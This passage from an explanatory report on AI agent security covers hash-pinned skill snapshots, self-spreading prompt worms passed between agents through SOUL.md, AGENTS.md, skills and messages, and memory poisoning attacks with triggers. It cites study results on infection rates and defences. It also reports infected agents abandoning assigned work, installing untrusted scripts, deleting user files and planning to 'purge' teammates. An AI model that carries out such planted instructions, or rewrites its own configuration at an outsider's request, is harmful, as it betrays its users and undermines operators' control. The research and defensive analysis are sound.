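In all these cases, someone approved one version and a program or agent used another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. More careful initial checks would not have solved it. Someone might have noticed AIR's false address, but the Paperclip skills were exact copies of honest ones on 5 July, so no reviewer could have found anything wrong with their text. An approval has to apply to exact content, because a name, an address or even a version number can later point to different content.

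### How to import a snapshot

A snapshot import ties the approval to the content. A careful version has six steps.

1. Copy the skill and everything it refers to into a store that the publisher cannot change. Red Hat (2026) explains that a SKILL.md file can point to further text files and to scripts, which may depend on other software. The importer has to follow all these references, along with links to web pages and other skills, and then the references inside those. Each link should end up pointing to a local copy, or the importer should delete it.
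2. Review the copy, not the live page. Some of the scam sites that Manifold found showed their redirects only to certain visitors, so a reviewer and an agent could open the same address and get different pages. With a local copy, both read the same text.
3. Compute a hash of the whole collection.
4. Record the hash with the source, the date and the reviewer's decision, somewhere the agents cannot edit. OpenClaw agents can rewrite the files in their own workspace, so a record kept there would offer little protection.
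5. Recompute the hash before each use, and refuse to load the skill if it doesn't match the record.
6. Treat every update as a new import, with its own review and hash.

For the third step, the software can list the files in a fixed order, hash each one, and then hash the list:

H = SHA-256(path₁ ‖ SHA-256(file₁) ‖ … ‖ pathₙ ‖ SHA-256(fileₙ))

Here ‖ joins the items in an unambiguous format. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns text of any length into 64 characters. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9. Because the list includes the file paths, the final hash also changes if someone adds, removes or renames a file. Identifying the author still requires a signature.

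### A change the hash catches and one it misses

Suppose a company imported one of the copied Paperclip skills on 8 July. A reviewer reads the skill's files, finds them harmless and records the hash. On 12 July the company's software fetches the latest version, which now includes the malicious setup guide. The guide changes the list of file hashes, so the final hash no longer matches and the software keeps the old version, without having to detect that the guide is malicious. A reviewer can then compare the two versions and focus on the changes, which include an instruction to download and run a program from an unfamiliar server.

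Now suppose the company imported brand-landingpage in May. It copied SKILL.md and the files that came with it, but left the links to the documentation as they were. AIR then rewrites one of the linked pages. The company's files haven't changed, so the hash matches and the software loads the skill. The agent follows the link and runs AIR's script.

If the company had also copied the documentation while it was still genuine, and changed the link to point to the copy, the agent would have read Google's instructions. But those instructions involve installing a software kit, and if the agent installs the newest version, it is again using something that nobody at the company has reviewed, as happened with event-stream. So the company also has to import a fixed version of the kit and of everything the kit depends on. It then has to stop the agent from installing software from anywhere else, because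 an agent that runs into trouble may search the web for newer instructions.

A partial import would have failed in the same way with Ash's constitution. The memory file contained only the link to the constitution, so the file's hash would still have matched after each of Negev's edits.

Some developers leave the links live and watch for changes. Snyk's *claude-agent-sdk* (2026) describes a skill with a script that fetches and hashes the web pages the skill relies on. This can alert a maintainer when a page changes, but it protects the agent only if the agent uses the same text that the script checked. Web pages also change for trivial reasons, such as a new date or advertisement, so hashing whole pages would often cause false alarms.

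### What a snapshot costs

A snapshot preserves anything harmful that was already there. In the Paperclip case, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding software on 6 July, five days before changing the skills. A company that imported the entire repository on 8 July would have stored that code, and the copy's hash would have matched at every check. The ClawHavoc skills, which were malicious when their publishers uploaded them, would also have passed. A waiting period before use gives others time to discover such problems, which a hash check cannot detect.

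Snapshots also go out of date. AIR's excuse for sending agents to a live page was convincing because new software changes quickly, and a copy of the documentation would eventually have given wrong instructions. An old copy of a script may also contain a security flaw that its author has since fixed.

A fixed copy of a skill is useless for some purposes. *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe* (2025), a study of skills for Amazon's voice assistant, notes that content which changes without a new release is essential for weather, transport and financial information. An importer can keep a fixed copy of the instructions and leave only the data live. This is fairly safe if the data are numbers, because ordinary software can check that a temperature is a number before it reaches the model. Live text is harder to make safe, because the model may treat a sentence in a weather report as an instruction.

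Corrections don't reach the copies either. If a payment note's author corrects an error in it, every agent with a snapshot keeps reading the old claim until someone imports the new version. Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace also leaves existing copies in place. Zenity warns that copies of the Paperclip instructions may survive in other repositories and on users' machines. PromptArmor found that about 46 percent of the skills it collected were duplicates, so one removal often leaves other copies available.

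Zenity published the hashes of malicious skill archives, and a company that has kept the hashes of the archives it imported can check them for matches in seconds. The check finds only exact copies, though, so an attacker can avoid it by changing a single character.

Reviewing updates is probably the largest ongoing burden. A company with a few dozen skills that seldom change can manage it, and the effort is easy to justify because skills can run programs. A person could not realistically review every change to a shared store that receives hundreds of short notes a day. Approving updates automatically would save that work, but it would also have let in the malicious Paperclip guide on 11 July.

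## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

The Paperclip attacker needed agents to fetch the malicious skills from a public source. A worm takes the attacker less effort to spread, because every agent it affects passes it on. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm for language models in 2024 and named it Morris II, after a computer worm from 1988. Text in an email made an AI email assistant carry out a harmful task and copy the text into the messages it wrote. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an updated test with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and a single doctored image reached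 almost all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got text to spread through a simulated town of up to 50 GPT-4o agents. The text died out after three turns unless it also manipulated the model that rated how important each memory was. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts three AI worms among 36 prompt-based attacks, including AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through code repositories.

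In Morris II and Agent Smith, the surrounding software did much of the copying, because it stored incoming text or images unchanged. Many newer agents manage their own files, so they decide what to keep and what to tell others. Two experiments tested whether instructions can spread among such agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) concluded that the risk is real but currently limited. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026), first released as *ClawWorm*, found agents seriously exposed.

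### A coding team with one infected member

Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent adopting it to pass it on. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. They shared files, took tasks from a queue and could message one another. The five ordinary agents each kept a private memory file. The researchers gave the sixth a belief to spread and no tool except messaging.

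Two of the beliefs were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems). The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find wording that spread well, the researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the sixth agent's instructions over about nine generations, and kept the versions that won over the most teammates.

At the end, the software warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write in its memory. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales got a 1. To get a 3, it had to take up the cause, for example by proposing its own conservation measures. This standard is strict, but the ordinary agents' instructions told them to record teammates' ideas, which probably helped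 the beliefs get into memory.

The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread on all six models except DeepSeek, whose agents failed to write it to memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to a lack of ability, so a low score does not always mean that a model resisted.

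Infected agents also behaved differently. In one trial, Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email to do so. In another, Gemini agents abandoned their assigned work, wrote manifestos and set up scripts to preserve the belief. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent sent a request to the cloud machine's internal settings service. Agents more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined.

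The beliefs spread much less when the infected agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest. They usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others. Perhaps they would have spread further if the researchers had developed them on this network instead of the fully connected one. But the result exposes a weakness in the main experiment, where the infected agent could message everyone. It could have persuaded the whole team by itself, so high adoption doesn't show that any other agent passed the belief on.

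### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested repeated transmission directly. Each agent had its own computer, with an empty memory file and a SOUL.md file containing OpenClaw's default text. The researchers planted a self-spreading text in one agent's SOUL.md and connected that agent to a fresh one. The two could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the conversation, so only what was in the fresh agent's files could survive.

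A judge model read the conversation and the changed files. It counted the fresh agent as infected if the files reflected the text's content and would probably lead the agent to spread it the next time it woke up. Each infected agent then met more fresh agents. To keep the experiment affordable, the researchers ran the same number of meetings in every round and divided them among the infected agents. For example, if two out of ten agents were infected, each met five fresh agents in the next round. The share infected in each round is an estimate of the chance of infection per meeting.

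Besides beliefs, the researchers tested four instructions: to advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly change how the agent labels saved code, delete a user's files, and run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but how well they spread depended on where the agent stored them.

| Where the spreading agent kept the text | Share of later infected agents | New agent infected | Spreader failed to pass it on | New agent did not take it up |
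|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, planted by the researchers | first agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The difference between 55 and 17 percent is mainly because most agents with the text in an ordinary file never tried to pass it on. An agent always has SOUL.md in its system prompt, but it has to open an ordinary file and take the contents seriously before acting on them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also found that a file's usefulness to a worm depends on where the software inserts it into the context. This is a strong reason to keep shared knowledge out of instruction files, even when the knowledge looks harmless.

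### How many meetings an outbreak needs

Suppose each infected agent meets m agents that do not yet have the text, and each meeting infects the other agent with probability p. On average, it then causes

m × p

new infections. The number of infected agents grows when this is more than 1, which means when m is more than 1/p.

For text in SOUL.md, 1/0.55 is about 1.8, so an average of two meetings is enough. For text in another file, 1/0.17 is about 5.9, so the average must be six. Across both kinds of infected agent, in the proportions observed, the average p is about 0.50 and the threshold is about two meetings.

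If every infected agent meets three others, text in SOUL.md causes 1.65 new infections per agent. This is above the threshold, and the tenth generation contains about 150 infected agents for each original one. Text in ordinary files causes only 0.51 new infections per agent, so it stays below the threshold and dies out after reaching about one further agent for each original one.

These calculations assume that p stays the same from hop to hop and that infected agents meet only uninfected ones. The first assumption held fairly well in the experiment, but the second fails as an outbreak grows, because infected agents increasingly meet each other. The value of p also comes from long conversations between agents that mostly had nothing else to do, so p is probably lower in ordinary use.

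The simple rule also leaves out recovery, which Gu and colleagues include. In their simulation, half the agents ask questions in each round and the other half answer, and only the one asking can infect its partner. An infected agent recovers when the doctored image drops out of its limited picture memory. If β is the chance of infecting a partner and γ the chance of recovering in a given round, an agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks questions in half of them. It therefore infects about β/(2γ) others at the start of an outbreak, so the image dies out if

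β ≤ 2γ

With β at 0.55, the image would die out if at least 27.5 percent of infected agents recovered per round. So cleaning up infected agents can stop an outbreak even if new agents remain vulnerable, but it has to begin early. With no recovery and certain infection, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

### Content that changes while it spreads

Beliefs were harder to pass on accurately than requests for an action. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed beliefs through ten agent-to-agent hops and tested infected agents with indirect questions, such as a request for help shutting down outdated AI agents. Several beliefs faded even though the infection rate stayed about the same.

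In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. In another, an appeal for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a request that agents treat each other's minds as real. Agents retold the message in their own words, often making it more acceptable to themselves, and mixed it with the helpful character described in OpenClaw's default SOUL.md.

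Some versions, including all four action texts, avoided this by asking agents to copy them word for word, along with the request to copy. In a longer test, the researchers passed the four action texts through 20 hops, deleting every file except SOUL.md between meetings to make the changes easy to follow. All four survived. Two stayed close to the original, while the other two changed, and some of the changed versions infected new agents more often than the original did. The conditions were very artificial, but these versions became more infectious without an attacker revising them.

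Someone cleaning up after an outbreak could miss many infected files by searching for the original wording. After enough retelling, even a search by meaning might fail, because the remaining text could be about something else.

### Which agents resisted

Better models were not always safer in the chain experiment. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even its first agent, which had the text in its own SOUL.md, refused to follow it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

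Harmful content generally spread less well than benign content when the model recognized the harm. Haiku never spread the harmful beliefs, but it did spread the instructions to delete a user's files, which described the deletion as routine tidying. An attempt to develop similar instructions to steal passwords failed on Haiku after several tries but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Agents with an empty SOUL.md were infected by the texts more often than those with the default one. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't pass the text on. A vivid personality didn't protect agents. One that was told to talk like a pirate agreed to the installation script in character. Agents were much more suspicious when their instructions described the other agent as a contact on a social network.

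### A warning in the system prompt

The most effective protection was a short paragraph at the end of SOUL.md, with a warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and an instruction to refuse any request to do something and also pass the request on. A model had written the paragraph in a single attempt. With this warning, none of the four action texts spread. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its SOUL.md.

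Defences often stop working once attackers adapt. Lee and Tiwari tested a method that marks text with a special symbol to show where it came from. It stopped every attack at first, but 76 percent of attacks succeeded after they changed the attack. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced attacks by only 5 percent. Using both methods together stopped all the attacks they tried.

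Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore tried to defeat their own warning. Over 15 generations, they tested more than 150 new texts against it, giving the model that rewrote the texts full records of each failure. No text got past one hop, probably because agents only kept spreading texts that contained a clear request to be passed on, and the warning describes exactly that kind of request.

This is good evidence about Haiku 4.5, the only model tested. The test didn't cover texts that use a known technique for overriding a model's instructions, or biases that spread without any visible request. The warning also has to be present before the agent reads the text.

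### Failed outbreaks on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Because it seems an ideal place for a mind virus, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million of its posts, dating up to 18 March 2026. They first removed a cryptocurrency spam campaign, which made up about half the posts. A keyword search left about 35,000 candidates, and a language model identified roughly 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something. The researchers then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

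They found several attempts to spread self-copying instructions but no clear success. The most prominent was a request that agents post in a particular forum, repeat the invitation in future posts and save the rule in their memory. A few agents did so. But seven accounts that posted at regular, matching intervals produced most of the activity, and when they stopped, the other posts soon stopped too. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer. It also came with an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, but fewer than ten posts repeating the command came from other agents. Human owners who found it amusing may account for some of the rest.

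The search could easily have missed subtle attempts, because it began with keywords for obvious ones. It also covered only posts, so it could not detect an agent that saved the text without posting about it. But it would probably have found an outbreak large enough to take over the network.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small copy of Moltbook and tried to develop posts that would spread there. Some posts infected their first reader, but none infected an agent at the second hop, because infected agents wrote vaguer posts that had to compete with many others. The researchers had more success only when an installation script rewrote SOUL.md, so that the agent no longer had to copy the text. In a test of one hop, this method infected about 60 percent of Gemini 3 Flash agents and 5 percent of GPT-5.4 agents.

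Even a 5 percent rate could matter on a social network, because the threshold at that rate is 20 meetings and a popular post can easily have more than 20 readers. The loss of the message when agents reposted it probably protected Moltbook more than the small number of contacts did.

### AgentWorm's route through the configuration

Zhang and colleagues built their attack around a lasting change to the agent's instructions, the method that had worked best in the Moltbook copy. They ran OpenClaw unmodified on a closed network. OpenClaw keeps its working rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which, like SOUL.md, is part of the system prompt. OpenClaw does not check who wrote each line, so if one agent persuades another to save a message in that file, the message becomes one of the second agent's standing instructions.

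The attack reached the victim through a web page, a skill or a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the victim added the attack text to AGENTS.md, carried out a task after a restart, and then passed the text on while answering an ordinary message. The task was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources, or fetch further commands from the attacker. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of route, task and model, for a total of 2,250.

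| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most successful route for every model except MiniMax. The difference was clearest for GLM-5, which rejected most requests that arrived by message or web page but accepted 90 percent of those in a skill, probably because agents expect skills to contain setup instructions. However, the researchers had put the malicious skills in place beforehand, so the 82 percent figure does not account for the chance that ClawHub's scanners would have blocked them.

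Retries also helped the attack. An infected agent could try up to three times to convince its target, with up to eight turns per try. Attacks on Kimi succeeded 22 percent of the time on the first try and 40 percent with retries. For MiniMax, the figures were 62 and 84 percent. Once the text was in AGENTS.md, agents never removed it on their own. In all 90 further trials, it was still there after five restarts.

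The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Chains using skills lasted 4.8 hops on average, so most of them ended only because the experiment stopped at five. Chains using web pages averaged 4.1 hops. Chains using direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent rewrote the text and its commands gradually became vaguer. A skill or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, which avoids the problem that made the posts on the Moltbook copy fail.

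Zhang and colleagues then adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, which scans skills on installation and opens their full text only when needed. Hermes blocked the original versions every time. Adapted versions passed the scanner and succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for skills on OpenClaw. So the weakness is not specific to OpenClaw, though Hermes's extra barriers helped. However, this test used only MiniMax, the most compliant of the five models.

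The paper also projects how the infection would spread among 40,000 agents if each infected agent contacted five others per cycle. If operators clean up 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, 95 to 97 percent of all agents end up infected. Even if they clean up half, 37 to 58 percent remain infected. The arithmetic follows from the success rates, but the projection assumes that every agent keeps the default settings and has long conversations with five suitable partners per cycle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that busy channels, watchful people and different settings would slow the spread, so the projection is best read as describing a very uniform network with no defences.

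### Why sandboxing stopped it

Written rules helped against AgentWorm, but much less than in the chain experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules, based on advice from OpenClaw users, on four of the models. Without rules, 65 percent of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 percent, and a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53 percent. Explicitly forbidding the agent to change its own configuration at the request of others reduced it to 37 percent. Once the harmful text was in AGENTS.md alongside the rule against it, agents tended to follow whichever was more specific.

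Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped all three harmful tasks, so the official success rate fell to zero. That rate was misleading, because OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool, and the text still got into AGENTS.md in 75 percent of trials and passed to other agents in 70 percent. These agents carried the text without doing visible harm, but an attacker who found a task that needed no forbidden command could use them immediately.

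OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the infection itself, and no attack succeeded with any route, task or model. The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards their file changes when the session ends, so the text never reaches the real AGENTS.md. This result depends much less on the model than the others do, because the software discards the changes no matter what the agent decides.

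However, resetting the sandbox doesn't prevent beliefs from spreading within a single session, as they did in the coding team. It also discards useful changes along with harmful ones. If agents are supposed to learn from each other, they need another way to save lessons, with its own checks.

Hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could read 82 of them, including 14 from active deployments and 36 backups of settings that people had used. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox. Of the 36 backups, 29 restricted who could connect to the agent, so these users had thought about security, but a worm arriving through an approved channel passes that check. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and finding no cases in a sample of 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 percent. Low use is still plausible,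 because users must turn the sandbox on themselves. Security measures can also be inconvenient, and one operator weakened OpenClaw's system for approving commands because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies found more similar rates of spread than their conclusions suggest. Text in SOUL.md infected 55 percent of new agents in the chain experiment, and AgentWorm's direct messages also succeeded 55 percent of the time. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and definitions differ, but both are far above the rate needed for an outbreak among agents that meet often.

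One difference is how the instructions spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly studied persuasion, in which every agent has to accept an idea and then argue for it. AgentWorm could also spread through installation, where an agent only has to recommend a skill or a link. The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues with the installation script also suggests that this difference matters, because the script was the only thing that worked on the Moltbook copy.

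The choice of models matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and so none as resistant as Sonnet 4.6. Their results are still relevant to many users, because four of their five models were among the ten most popular for OpenClaw on the service OpenRouter in March 2026. Neither study tested newer models such as Opus 5, which resist prompt injection better.

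The studies also treat defences differently. Papadopoulos and colleagues find the warning reassuring because anyone could add it. Zhang and colleagues look at what people have added, and report that 55 percent of 393 SOUL.md templates shared by OpenClaw users contained no security advice. Few if any had a rule protecting the agent's configuration; the paper gives the number as zero in one place and fewer than five in another.

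It is still unclear why a warning gave near-total immunity in one study and modest protection in the other. Skills explain only part of the difference, since direct messages still succeeded 35 percent of the time under the strictest rules. The warnings also differed, with one describing requests to spread something, which every worm has to make, and the other listing forbidden changes. Testing the first warning on Zhang and colleagues' models would be an easy way to find out whether the wording or the model made the difference.

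Attackers often have easier options than a worm, which Papadopoulos and colleagues give as a further reason for calm. In a team whose agents share one machine, compromising a single agent gives access to everything. On a social network, an attacker can flood the site with posts. A worm becomes worthwhile when the valuable agent is deep inside an organisation and only other agents can reach it. Companies are starting to build such systems. Once many agents are infected, resetting them one at a time lets the others reinfect them.

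An outbreak across all public agents seems unlikely at present, because models and settings vary and messages degrade. But a company that runs many identical agents on a compliant model, with default settings and a shared channel, should take AgentWorm's figures seriously.

### What suspicion costs

Agents that distrust every unusual message will also reject legitimate ones. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this effect with older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. To succeed, the instruction usually had to pass through several agents before reaching the one that controlled the lab's robot.

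The researchers compared two defences. The first was a warning in the system prompt. The second, which they called a vaccine, was an invented first memory in which the agent safely handled a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active one, in which it also alerted the other agents. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how often they agreed.

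| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines prevented slightly more explosions than warnings, but the difference is within the margin of error. Their clear advantage was keeping agents cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of harmless requests without a warning, 26 percent with the passive warning and 17 percent with the active one. An example of good judgement may teach a model which requests to refuse, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unfamiliar.

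Vaccines did not help every model. The active vaccine made GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly less safe, and the passive one had no effect on GPT-4o mini. Vaccines are also false memories that the operator plants in the agent. Someone who later traces the agent's decisions through its memory would find a record of an event that never happened, so the operator should at least label the entry.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did not run a comparable test of cooperation for their own warning. It tells agents to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on, but many ordinary requests between teammates take that form. If a payment service changed its address, for example, an agent might tell a colleague to use the new one and let the others know, and a colleague that followed the warning literally would refuse.

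## False entries in memory that several agents read

A false entry in a shared store reaches every agent with a matching task through the store's search, whereas a worm needs each agent to pass it on. The attacker needs only one successful write, which an agent usually makes during its normal work.

### How outside text becomes a trusted entry

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might believe the email and leak one invoice, but an agent with memory could save the claim as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice.

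Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department reads such an email while looking for something else. During the session, labels in the agent's context distinguish the email from the user's request. When the session ends, a model summarises what seems worth keeping and writes "Outgoing invoices also go to the billing partner", with the attacker's address. The software saves this sentence without the email or its label. Weeks later, a second agent searches the store for how to send an invoice and finds what looks like a company rule, with nothing to show that it came from an outsider.

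*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that agents write to long-term memory. They may save something because of an explicit request, or because of a standing rule in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. The software may also have them condense the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends (compaction). Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill.

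Dash and colleagues identify nine weaknesses in these processes, and several explain how the invoice rule lost its source. When a context contains text from many sources, a model can't reliably tell which passage came from which source. Compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted material apart. Rules about what to save, including OpenClaw's, are often vague. The software usually saves whatever the model chooses without checking it.

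An attacker can exploit each of these points. Repeating a claim across several documents makes a model treat it as important when summarising them. A document of the right length can fill the context and trigger compaction while the attacker's text is still there. A hidden instruction can tell the agent to save a note the next time the user says something like "yes". The hardest entries to detect contain no instructions, only invented facts or invented records of a past success in the format the agent uses for its own experiences.

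Dash and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and about half succeeded on average. They counted an attack as successful if the intended content, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. Agents that saved and retrieved more readily were easier to poison, but the same behaviour makes memory useful. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection, since an invented fact contains no command for them to detect. The study did not cover memory stores that several users share, where the person who plants an entry and the person it harms can be strangers.

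### From database access to workplace chat

AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory from 2024, planted records that the agent retrieved only when a query contained a chosen trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that this required writing directly to the memory database, which outsiders can rarely do. A later attack, MINJA, needed only ordinary conversation with the agent, but the attacker had to prepare a separate text for each question they wanted to affect.

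Wang and colleagues studied a more realistic way for false entries to get into memory, through messages to a shared assistant. Companies have begun to put a single assistant into a team's chat channel, where it saves facts from everyone's messages in one memory. Anthropic's Claude Tag works this way in Slack. Some medical assistants summarise conversations with patients into records that several clinicians read. Any member of such a channel, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence the answers that the others get.

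Attacking these assistants is difficult because they don't save messages word for word. A model extracts what seems important, splits unrelated statements into separate entries and rewrites them. A trigger that looks like noise would disappear or end up in a different entry from the false claim.

Wang and colleagues got around this by having a language model write a sentence in which the trigger and the claim depend on each other. For example, a message might state that refunds under the "Halvern scheme" need no approval. They also ran a computer search for triggers that another model would classify as names, because summarisers tend to leave names unchanged. The search put each candidate trigger into many sentences, converted the sentences to vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and favoured triggers that brought these vectors close together and kept them far from those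 of ordinary text. The false entry should then be retrieved only for later questions that contain the trigger.

At best, the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time. It also remained effective against paraphrasing and filters for odd-looking text. But the trigger still has to come up later, so the attacker can hide it in a document that a colleague will ask the assistant to summarise, or choose words that the team is likely to use anyway.

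Wang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks fail against memory systems that select and rewrite what they store, but that seems too strong as a general rule. In MemoryDojo's tests, four of five systems stored at least part of a plain malicious instruction with no trigger at least 98 percent of the time. The fifth, Mem0, uses a model to extract individual facts, and it still stored at least part of the instruction 61 percent of the time.

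### One poisoned result, followed through later tasks

MemoryDojo follows a false entry from the first write through later tasks. Yang and colleagues gave an agent sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack. Each task was a separate session with a fresh context. The memory system retrieved whatever seemed relevant before each session and processed a record of the session afterwards. The researchers added the attacker's text only once, to the result of a tool call in the first session. The main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

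The five memory systems store information differently. A-MEM keeps notes and links related ones. Graphiti builds a network of facts about how people and things are related. Letta has several levels of memory, including a core that supplies context in every session. Mem0 keeps extracted facts, and Memora links such facts to the episodes they came from.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the poison got into memory, how often later searches returned it, and how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted. They report the last of these as behavioural reach, the share of sequences in which the attack worked in at least one later task, and task-level reach, the share of all later tasks in which it worked. Neither counts the session in which the agent first read the poison, so any effect they count must have come through memory.

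The researchers also gave a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of the memory system and had it improve the attacker's text over several rounds of practice tasks. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the original text first, then the figure for the improved text.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which a search returned poison | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|
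| A-MEM | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Memora | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |
| Letta | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Graphiti | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |

A-MEM was the most vulnerable to the original text, with a behavioural reach of 45.70 percent and a task-level reach of 21.02 percent. Task-level reach is the product of two rates:

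task-level reach = share of tasks that retrieve the poison × share of those in which the agent acts on it

For A-MEM, this is 0.898 × 0.234, or about 21 percent. Graphiti and Mem0 had equally low task-level reach with the original text, but for different reasons. Graphiti's searches seldom returned the poison. In one banking run, the store contained the attacker's complete text, but the search returned only short facts that omitted it. Mem0's searches returned the poison in more than half of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 14 percent of those.

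Letta showed a third pattern. The original text affected only 17 percent of sequences but 15 percent of tasks. In those sequences, it apparently influenced most of the tasks that followed, probably because it had entered the core memory. The worms in the chain experiment gained the same advantage from text in SOUL.md.

Optimisation raised task-level reach by 2 to 31 percentage points. Letta had the largest increase, mostly because the agent acted on the poison in 64 percent of the tasks where it was retrieved, up from 24 percent. The optimised texts also worked on three models that were not used to develop them.

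With Graphiti and Mem0, the optimised text was less conspicuous at first. Mem0's agent carried out the attack in the first session 10 percent of the time, down from 21 percent, but task-level reach rose from 8 to 21 percent. Someone who watched the agent only while it read the poisoned source would have concluded that the optimised text was weaker.

A false entry is less likely to affect any particular task when it competes with many other entries. In another test, the researchers mixed tasks from all four areas and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Task-level reach was then at most 5.3 percent, and Letta's was zero. But Memora's agent still carried out the attack at least once in 45 percent of sequences. In a store that many agents search all day, a false entry will still come up sometimes.

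### Entries that lead to more entries

The poison also spread within the memory. Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the first session to find the entries that first contained the poison. They then checked whether later searches returned those entries or others that had since picked up the same content. With the original text, 18 to 40 percent of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these later entries, depending on the memory system. With the optimised text, 37 to 63 percent did.

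The software left retrieved memories out of its record of each session, so retrieving the poison was not enough to save it again. The agent had to act on the poison or mention it, and the memory system then recorded that as part of the agent's work. In the invoice example, a new entry might state that the agent had sent the March invoices to the billing partner as usual. The next search could return both the rule and a case of an agent following it.

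Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. Agents acted on retrieved poisoned entries more often when more of these entries had spread. But the optimised wording could have caused both the spread and the agents' actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether repetition itself persuades agents.

MemoryDojo tested one agent over successive sessions. If several agents shared the memory, other, honest agents would run some of the later sessions and write entries under their own names. Deleting the attacker's original entry would leave these later entries in place, making it harder to remove all the false information.

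### A policy that nobody had issued

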